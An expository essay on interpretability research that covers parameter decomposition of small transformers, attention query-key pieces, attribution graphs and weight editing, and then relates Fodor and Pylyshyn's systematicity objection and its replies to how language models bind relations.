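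The size of VPD's dictionary didn't seem to determine its contents. Bushnaq and colleagues compared small and large versions of several decompositions. When they enlarged a transcoder's dictionary from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, 57% of the features in the small version had more than one close match in the large one, which suggests that the larger dictionary had split them. Between the smallest and largest versions of VPD, the figure was 2.7%. Enlarging VPD's dictionary also didn't increase the number of pieces it used.

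However, the weights did not determine a single set of features. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD from different random starting points, the closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the directions written and 0.52 for the directions read, where 1 means identical. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81. The researchers aren't sure how much this matters, because a network might have many equally faithful decompositions. If there are many, whether a model really uses composed or factored features may not always have one answer.

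### Attention computations across several heads

The results for attention bear most directly on relations. A query piece and a key piece together contribute

(V_Q·x)(U_Q·U_K)(V_K·y)

to an attention score, where x is the activation at the position doing the reading and y is the activation at the position it might read from. This resembles Kamath and colleagues' breakdown of the query-key match, including the dependence on distance, but the directions come from the weights instead of an SAE. Each piece also has a part in every head of its layer, so one pair of pieces can influence several heads at once.

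In the model's second layer, VPD found one query piece and one key piece whose interaction favours recent tokens in several of the six heads. The query piece was needed at 96.7% of positions and the key piece at 99.8%. Researchers would usually attribute this behaviour to one head, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and call it a previous-token head. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect. The heads mostly seemed to carry different information forward, so they were not just duplicating one another.

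The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation and similar tokens. This second pair makes most of the heads attend to earlier commas, full stops and line breaks, at distances that vary by head. A head's behaviour can therefore combine several pairs, each of which can act through several heads.

A third case looks more like a grammatical relation. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key piece responds to "it". The query piece also responds strongly to the verb in "she is", but the model usually doesn't need it there, because no matching key comes before the verb. The two pieces are multiplied together, so whether the model needs the query piece depends on another word in the sentence.

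But the pair often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. It responds more to the presence of both words than to one being the subject of the other. A researcher who labelled this match "subject of" would be claiming a relation that the weights don't reliably compute, which is the mistake the statement test is meant to catch.

### Paths through the whole model

Bushnaq and colleagues also built attribution graphs from the pieces. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and the graph for this prediction has 150 pieces. One path carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost", and another responds to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. The attention on the first path comes from pieces that are active almost everywhere and mainly fetch information from the previous token. The model therefore gets the right pronoun at least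 partly because "princess" is next to "lost", rather than by identifying who lost something.

Another prompt, "< u , v", requires the model to close a bracket. The second layer carries information about the opening bracket to "v". This information seems to help trigger a query in the third layer that matches opening brackets, which then brings over more detail about which kind of bracket to close. One can follow how the output of the first attention step affects the query of the second.

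Much smaller graphs can be misleading. With only six pieces on, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895. But when the adversarial search could turn the others partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces produce the right answer in isolation but don't explain how the rest of the model avoids wrong answers. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have this problem, since researchers often find circuits by removing as much of a network as possible.

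Their own decomposition is only partly robust. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces can completely change the output. It might be a mistake to require perfect robustness, because an adversary could also exploit harmless interference between unused pieces, but nobody knows how much robustness is enough.

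### Decomposing only part of a model

Vigouroux and Sharkey's variant needs less computing power because it decomposes only what the model uses on a chosen set of texts. The pieces alone have to reproduce the model's output on those texts. On all other text, the model can also use one large leftover component per matrix, which nobody tries to interpret. They applied the variant to the same four-layer model and found 1,638 pieces for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, with about 7% of the computing power of the full decomposition.

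They also studied a 12-layer model that had learned two conventions of Python programming. After "import numpy as" it predicts "np", and after "import pandas as" it predicts "pd". They chose two pairs of pieces, one in an attention layer's value matrix and one in an MLP, and exchanged the directions that the members of each pair write. In simplified form, this changes

v(np)u(numpy)ᵀ + v(pd)u(pandas)ᵀ

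into

v(pd)u(numpy)ᵀ + v(np)u(pandas)ᵀ

The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is a kind of swap test for stored facts. The four directions are the same before and after the edit, but the pieces of the weights differ because each piece reads one particular direction and writes another. So at least for these short memorised sequences, the weights contain the pairing in a form that researchers can find and change.

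However, the method has its own version of the composed-feature problem. If two pieces in the same matrix are always active together on the chosen texts, in constant proportion, the method may merge them into one. For the numpy and pandas prompts, it found 77 pieces in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition used 1,708 on the same inputs. Similarly, if every red thing in the chosen texts were a square, the method could merge "red" and "square" into one piece. Researchers have to choose texts that vary the things they want to tell apart, so they need some idea of the features beforehand.

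The variant can also miss mechanisms that duplicate one another, because the model may need only one of them to produce the right output. Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs of this in the CSS decomposition. The directions written by query and key pieces were also less consistent between runs than those written by other pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey suggest that the query and key directions may change together, so that queries still match the right keys. In that case, the match would be better determined than either set of directions.

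### Where the labels come from

To label the pieces of a weight matrix, Bushnaq and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, up to 30 passages in which each piece mattered, along with the tokens that usually occurred there and the studied model's predictions, and asked for a label of about eight words. The labels are therefore based on what the studied model does on real text. Some were wrong or incomplete. For example, two query pieces were mostly active just after the first token of a text, but their labels omitted this. Some pieces also lack a single meaning, such as one that responds both to words about women and to scientific contexts.

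Activations come in even earlier, because the network that estimates which pieces matter takes the model's activations as input. One commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument argued more generally that knowing everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B doesn't tell you what A and B are. The same weights could be harmless for one set of inputs and dangerous for another.

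Parameter decomposition changes how researchers choose the features, but they still need the activations to interpret them. The decomposition shows some kinds of composition directly, since each piece joins an input to an output, and the product U_Q·U_K shows which queries match which keys.

The pieces are fixed weights, so they can't distinguish the two sentences about Alice and Bob. The list of pieces the model needs, pooled across positions, could also be the same for both sentences, so one would have to include how strongly each piece responds at each position.

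VPD's method for grouping pieces into larger mechanisms has a related weakness. It groups pieces that the model needs at the same token position, but a query piece and the key piece it matches may work at different positions. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the method might therefore never put the two halves of an induction head in the same group.

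## Causal links and constituent structure: Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection and its replies

The main objection to the idea that circuits supply relations predates mechanistic interpretability. In the 1980s, many researchers hoped to explain the mind with connectionist networks, in which simple units excite or inhibit one another through weighted connections. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) objected that the connections in such a network show only which units affect which. They argued that thoughts also have parts and a grammar, which a diagram of causes leaves out.

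### What an arrow means

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from A&B, the statement that A and B are both true. The connectionist machine has three nodes, labelled "A&B", "A" and "B", with arrows from the first to the other two. It infers A when activity at the first node causes activity at the second. The other machine, which they call classical, works on structured symbols, as an ordinary computer does. It writes expressions on a tape, and its one rule is to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears.

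Both machines infer A from A&B. But the expression "A&B" on the tape literally contains "A", and the rule depends on this. The same rule takes "C&D" to "C" and "(A&B)&C" to "A&B". In the connectionist machine, the node for A&B does not contain the node for A, and inferring C from C&D would take more nodes and arrows. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms, "A" is a constituent of the expression on the tape but not of the node.

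The labels make this easy to miss, because the label "A&B" contains an "A". But only the people reading the diagram use the labels. If we relabelled every node, the connectionist machine would go through the same steps, whereas changing the symbols on the tape would change what the classical machine does.

The same caution applies to SAE features. Suppose a dictionary has a feature labelled "Alice" and another labelled "goes with Alice" that is active at cities. The labels share a word, but the two directions may be unrelated. They would be related if the network used one matrix to turn every person's direction into the matching "goes with" direction, as in the code Ax + By. Researchers can find out whether it does only by examining the network, since the labels don't show it.

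Arrows can mislead in a similar way. Linguists draw graphs to show how a sentence is put together, and one could write "John → loves → the girl" to show the constituents of a thought. An arrow in a network diagram looks the same, but according to Fodor and Pylyshyn it can mean only that one node's state affects another's, not that one node is part of the other or grammatically related to it. The arrows in attribution graphs have the same limitation. An arrow from "Alice" to "Paris" could appear whether Alice lives in Paris, hates it or has never been there.

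### Features for roles

One could try to put the grammar into the features. "John loves Mary" would become the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, which differs from the set for "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that this breaks down with two clauses. The set for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" is

{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}

and the same six features fit three other beliefs:

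- John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary.
- John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally.
- John hates Sally and Bill loves Mary.

"Mary-patient" doesn't show whether Mary is loved or hated. Role matrices fail in the same way when they hold two pairs. With n clauses and n different verbs, there are n! ways to match agents to verbs and n! ways to match patients to verbs, so (n!)² beliefs share one list, which is 4 beliefs for two clauses and 36 for three.

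More specific features, such as one for John as the hater of Sally, would remove the ambiguity. But Fodor and Pylyshyn calculate that a network would need roughly as many of these features as the language has sentences. They cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Even these features couldn't distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". The features could instead have a grammar of their own, but then representations would have constituents, as Fodor and Pylyshyn claim.

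### Systematicity and the dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence for constituents is systematicity, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". People who had learned English by memorising a phrase book could easily have gaps like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn think that animals' abilities are generally systematic too, apart from special cases such as recognising the shape of a predator. They were prepared to bet that an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can usually also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

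Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by saying that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, which contribute the same thing to each. If every thought were a separate node, having one would give no reason to expect the other. Role features don't help, because "John-agent" and "John-patient" would be as unrelated as any other two features.

Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, sets out the resulting dilemma. If a network has structured representations, and its processes respond to that structure, then it implements a classical system and connectionism adds nothing new about thought. If the network lacks such representations, it can't explain systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as a theory of how brains implement classical systems.

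The premise that thought is systematic is open to some doubt. Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, cites evidence that young children's language is only partly systematic. But most replies accept that adult thought is systematic and try to explain its systematicity without a classical system.

### Whether recoverable parts are causes

Smolensky's answer was to bind each word to its role by taking the tensor product of their vectors, then add up the results. One can repeat these steps to follow the grammar of a sentence. As Aydede explains it, one binds "loves" and "Mary" to their roles in the predicate, adds the results, and binds the sum to the role of predicate. Adding "John", bound to the role of subject, gives a single vector for "John loves Mary". Under certain conditions, a network can recover all three words from this vector. The vector therefore seems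 to have structure, although no group of units is reserved for "John".

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this is the wrong kind of structure. In a passage that Aydede quotes, they stipulate that one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened", where a token is a physical instance. Nobody can write "A&B" without writing "A", but a network can produce the vector for the sentence without the vector for "John" being present. Further computation can recover the vector for "John", but they argue that until then it isn't there, so it can't cause anything.

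Hadley answers that John's vector helped produce the sentence vector and gave it certain mathematical properties, which then affect what the network does. On this view, the constituent does have effects, because a cause of a cause is a cause. This argument seems insufficient, because something can help produce a result without being present in it. Fodor and Pylyshyn make a similar distinction about labels, which a designer may consult when wiring a network but which have no effect once it is running.

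A better answer looks at what the vector does afterwards. Suppose that r = A v(John) + B v(Mary), and that a later neuron has input weights w. Its input is

w·r = w·A v(John) + w·B v(Mary)

Replacing John with Bill changes the first term but not the second. So the neuron can respond to who the agent is, even though the vectors for John and Mary are spread over the same units. The same is true of tensor products, which are also sums with one term for each word in its role.

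There is now experimental evidence for such effects. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the binding IDs of two places in a language model's activations, the model nearly always gave the other person's city. A binding ID is one term in a sum and has no neurons of its own. Fodor and McLaughlin's objection fails for such codes whether or not a term in a sum counts as a token. If it does, these constituents are tokened, and if a token must instead have its own place in the network, then constituents can be causes without being tokened.

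They were right, however, that being able to recover a constituent doesn't make it a cause.

### Structure without parts

Tim van Gelder argued that the debate had conflated two kinds of compositional representation. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), he calls a representation concatenative if it contains tokens of its constituents, as a written sentence contains words. A representation is functionally compositional if general and reliable procedures can build it from its constituents and break it down into them again, whether or not it contains them.

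His example is Gödel numbering, a way of turning logical formulas into numbers. Let the symbol for "not" be 3 and let P be 5. The number for "not P" is then

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

Van Gelder's slogan is that "representations of structure need not be structured representations". For example, factoring 1944 into 2³ × 3⁵ recovers the exponents 3 and 5, but neither number is part of the written numeral "1944".

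This shows that a representation can have structure without having physical parts. But concatenative and functional representations are harder to tell apart in activations than in numerals. Under van Gelder's definition, a representation is concatenative only if, for each constituent, some part *or feature* of the representation meets the criteria for being that constituent. If the criterion for "Alice" is a large inner product with v(Alice), a sum that includes v(Alice) meets it. The additive codes found in transformers may therefore be concatenative. A compressed product of Alice and Paris is more clearly functional, because it can be nearly perpendicular to the vectors for both.

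Aydede argues that this distinction doesn't separate connectionists from classicists. Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system as one whose representations have a combinatorial grammar and meaning, and whose processes respond to that grammar. Neither condition concerns how the parts are physically arranged, so a network that met both with functional compositionality would be a new and interesting kind of classical system. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper also requires complex symbols to contain their parts literally, so it gives some support to both sides, and to that extent they disagree about what the word "classical" means.

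### Using a whole without taking it apart

van Gelder conceded that connectionists had scarcely begun to design processes that could use such representations. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, argues that these processes would have to restore the parts first. He imagines tiny clerks who write sentences on blackboards and, to save space, store them as one-word abbreviations. To apply a general rule, such as "if I want some X and there is some in Y, find Y", they must expand an abbreviation and see what fills X and Y. They could skip this step only by learning a separate rule for every abbreviation, and they would then have lost the ability to handle new cases.

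An experiment in *Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) suggests that there is another option. One network compresses a sentence such as "John loves Michael" into 13 numbers, from which it can rebuild the sentence. Five possible words for each of the three places gave 125 active sentences, each with a passive version. Chalmers trained a second network to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence into the 13 numbers for its passive version without extracting the separate words. After training on 75 pairs, it was correct on all of the other 50, and it did equally well from passive to active.

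The result refutes the claim that a network must unpack a compressed sentence before it can do anything that depends on the grammar. It is weaker evidence about how far the method extends. Each word appeared in a given place about 15 times on average in the 75 training sentences, so the test sentences contained new combinations of words but probably no new words. Chalmers remarks that people can learn a transformation without seeing more than half of all possible sentences.

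Lee and colleagues' undersized attention head gives some further support, because it could find the right payload without keeping the parts of the address separate.

### An argument that proves too much

Chalmers also objects on purely logical grounds. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that networks with one node per concept can't represent structure, and that using patterns of activity instead of single nodes makes no difference. These two cases cover every network, so if the argument worked, no network could have compositional representations. But everyone, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, agrees that a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and that a Turing machine can have such representations.

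Fodor and Pylyshyn explicitly exempt classical implementations from their conclusion. Chalmers objects that their argument doesn't justify this exemption. He compares them to a scientist who proves that life can't arise on any planet and, when someone mentions Earth, replies that the proof applies to all the others. A revised argument that allowed for classical implementations might well allow for other networks too.

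He says the mistake is to assume that what holds for single nodes also holds for patterns of activity. When each concept has its own node, the only way to combine concepts is to activate their nodes together, which gives the same result for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". But patterns of activity can occur in different places or take different forms depending on what they combine with, much as a symbol in a Turing machine can appear on any square of the tape. Lormand, who sides with Fodor and Pylyshyn, similarly argues that their argument works only if different thoughts use different groups of nodes. If the thoughts are patterns over the same nodes, he says, a network that can have one already has the hardware for the other and only needs the right programming. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to the many existing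 attempts to build structured representations into networks and concluded that structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

Transformers differ even more from Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. The vector for "Paris" can appear at any token position, attention heads can copy it to later positions, and the same weights apply at every position. Fodor and Pylyshyn also describe the weights as a network's only form of memory, and argue that enlarging this memory requires changing the network's connections. But a transformer that processes a longer prompt stores more keys and values with the same weights, at least up to the longest prompt it can handle.

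One could restate the argument to cover every system without classical constituents, network or not. Chalmers replies that this version simply assumes that classical constituents are necessary.

His objection defeats the argument as a proof, but connectionists still owe an explanation of systematicity.

Fodor and McLaughlin demand an explanation of why systematicity is a law. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, they allow that Smolensky could wire a network to represent "bRa" whenever it can represent "aRb". But they object that he could equally well wire it to pair "aRb" with something unrelated, so the architecture does not explain the law. Chalmers answers that brains could be wired differently too, and that what matters is whether normal development reliably produces the right wiring.

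Hadley adds that classical symbols produce systematicity only when the system also has suitable algorithms. For example, a tape machine whose grammar allowed "John" only at the start of a sentence would have constituents but could never write "the girl loves John". So neither kind of system guarantees systematicity by itself.

This answer succeeds, but it makes systematicity in networks depend on training. For example, Li and Webb's small transformers used shared labels much less consistently on reversed prompts when they were trained with each token in a fixed role.

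The two sides never reached agreement. *On being systematically connectionist* (Niklasson and van Gelder, 1994) reported that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that a network had met the challenge. McLaughlin was still defending the challenge in *Systematicity redux* (2009).

### If the activations have structure

The dilemma carries over to circuits if we substitute activations for representations and weights for processes. If the weights respond to structure in the activations, then the structure is in the activations, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the network implements a classical system. Lormand similarly argues that representations of a particular input must be in the activations, because the weights don't vary from one input to the next. His argument rules out the strong version of the reply for in-context binding, as the swapped prompts did.

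Someone who holds the modest version can accept all of this and still deny that the network is merely an implementation. Aydede explains that in computer science, implementation requires a precise and complete mapping between two levels, as when a compiler translates a program into machine code. Language models don't fit a classical description that closely. A program that looked up one resident in a list of twenty would return that person's city, but the models in *Mixing Mechanisms* often returned a neighbour's. The models that Tang and colleagues studied marked a removed jar as an unlikely answer for every box. A description of the circuits can predict these errors, which a classical description of the task would not.

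The structure found so far may also not be rich enough to be classical. Binding IDs link Alice to Paris without specifying that she lives there, whereas in a classical representation of "John loves the girl", "loves" is itself a constituent. The small four-head transformer does better because its addresses include the relation. But most experiments on larger models used flat lists of pairs, so they didn't test whether a model can put one statement inside another, as sentences with "because" do.

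### If they do not

Now suppose that the activations have no structure. They must still differ between the two versions of the Alice and Bob prompt, but each pairing of person and city could have its own unanalysable feature. The weights would connect the feature for "Alice lives in Paris" to the answer "Paris", and likewise for every other pairing. A new city would need a separate feature and separate connections for each possible resident, and learning some of these would not help the network learn the rest. Such a circuit could answer every question it was trained on, but it would not explain how the network applies "lives in" to anyone new.

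For stored facts, a defender can reply that there is often no systematic ability to explain. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that the phrase book is a good model of learning vocabulary, because a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Similarly, knowing the capital of France doesn't enable anyone to name the capital of Chad, so a matrix that stores each capital separately leaves no such ability unexplained. But understanding the statement "Lyon is the capital of France" does involve a systematic ability, since anyone who knows the words and the grammar can understand it.

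In-context binding needs another answer, because extending relations by similarity does not fully explain it. Treating a new name like known names could explain how a network recognises "Alicia" as a person, but not how it finds her city, since Alice and Alicia may live in different cities despite their similar names.

An example from the philosopher Martin Davies, which Lormand adapts, shows why something more is necessary. A drinks machine takes four kinds of coin:

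| Coin | Drink |
|---|---|
| A | Coffee with milk |
| B | Coffee without milk |
| C | Tea with milk |
| D | Tea without milk |

Suppose that any machine that can handle A and D can also handle B and C, and that this is no accident. Then the machine must have one mechanism that makes coffee for both A and B, another that adds milk for both A and C, and so on. Each mechanism must respond to some property that its coins share. For example, the coffee coins could be round and the tea coins square, while the coins for milk could be red and the others blue.

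In a network, the weights contain the mechanisms, and the activations correspond to the coins. A circuit that reliably extends a relation to new members therefore needs activations with something in common, which leads back to the first half of the dilemma. But the shared feature needn't be a separate part. A coin's roundness and redness are in the same place, so Lormand denies that they are constituents.

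Lormand doubts that a connectionist system could combine many properties in this way, because a single node can be in very few states at once. Superposition may answer that doubt. Feature directions can each be spread over all the neurons in a layer, so that none has its own location, and one activation can combine dozens of them from a vocabulary of thousands. Pairings that a model spreads over several token positions do have separate parts, and he would presumably count those as classical.

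### Structure as use

A more radical answer is that a representation's structure consists in how the system uses it. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the structure is in the activations or the weights, because an activation has structure only in relation to the weights that act on it. Hadley comes close to this view in arguing that constituents have causal powers only against a background of processes, which in a network include the weights. Olah's view that parameters and activations depend on each other for their meaning also suggests it.

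Fodor and Pylyshyn's own examples give it some support. The expression "A&B" on the tape contains both "A" and "A&", but "A&" is not a constituent, so being a physical part of an expression is not enough to be a constituent of it. "A" differs from "A&" because the machine's rule copies "A" and never treats "A&" as a unit. Fodor and Pylyshyn make much the same point against feature sets. They observe that {John-subject, loves} is a subset of the features for "John loves Mary" but not a constituent of the sentence.

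However, use alone can't account for structure. The weights determine which differences count as structure, but they can't create a difference between two identical states, as the swapped prompts showed.

The view also needs a limit on what counts as use. Different prompts leave different activations in a language model, so a powerful enough decoder could recover every pairing from almost any state, much as a mathematician can recover a formula from its Gödel number. If any possible decoder counted, every model would represent every relation in its prompt, even a model that always gave the same answer. The network itself has to use the pairings, and that use has to extend to new members of the relation.

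Patching experiments can test for this, but probes alone can't. Huang and colleagues used probes to recover binding information from a vision transformer's summary activation. On this view, their result doesn't yet show that the activation has the structure.
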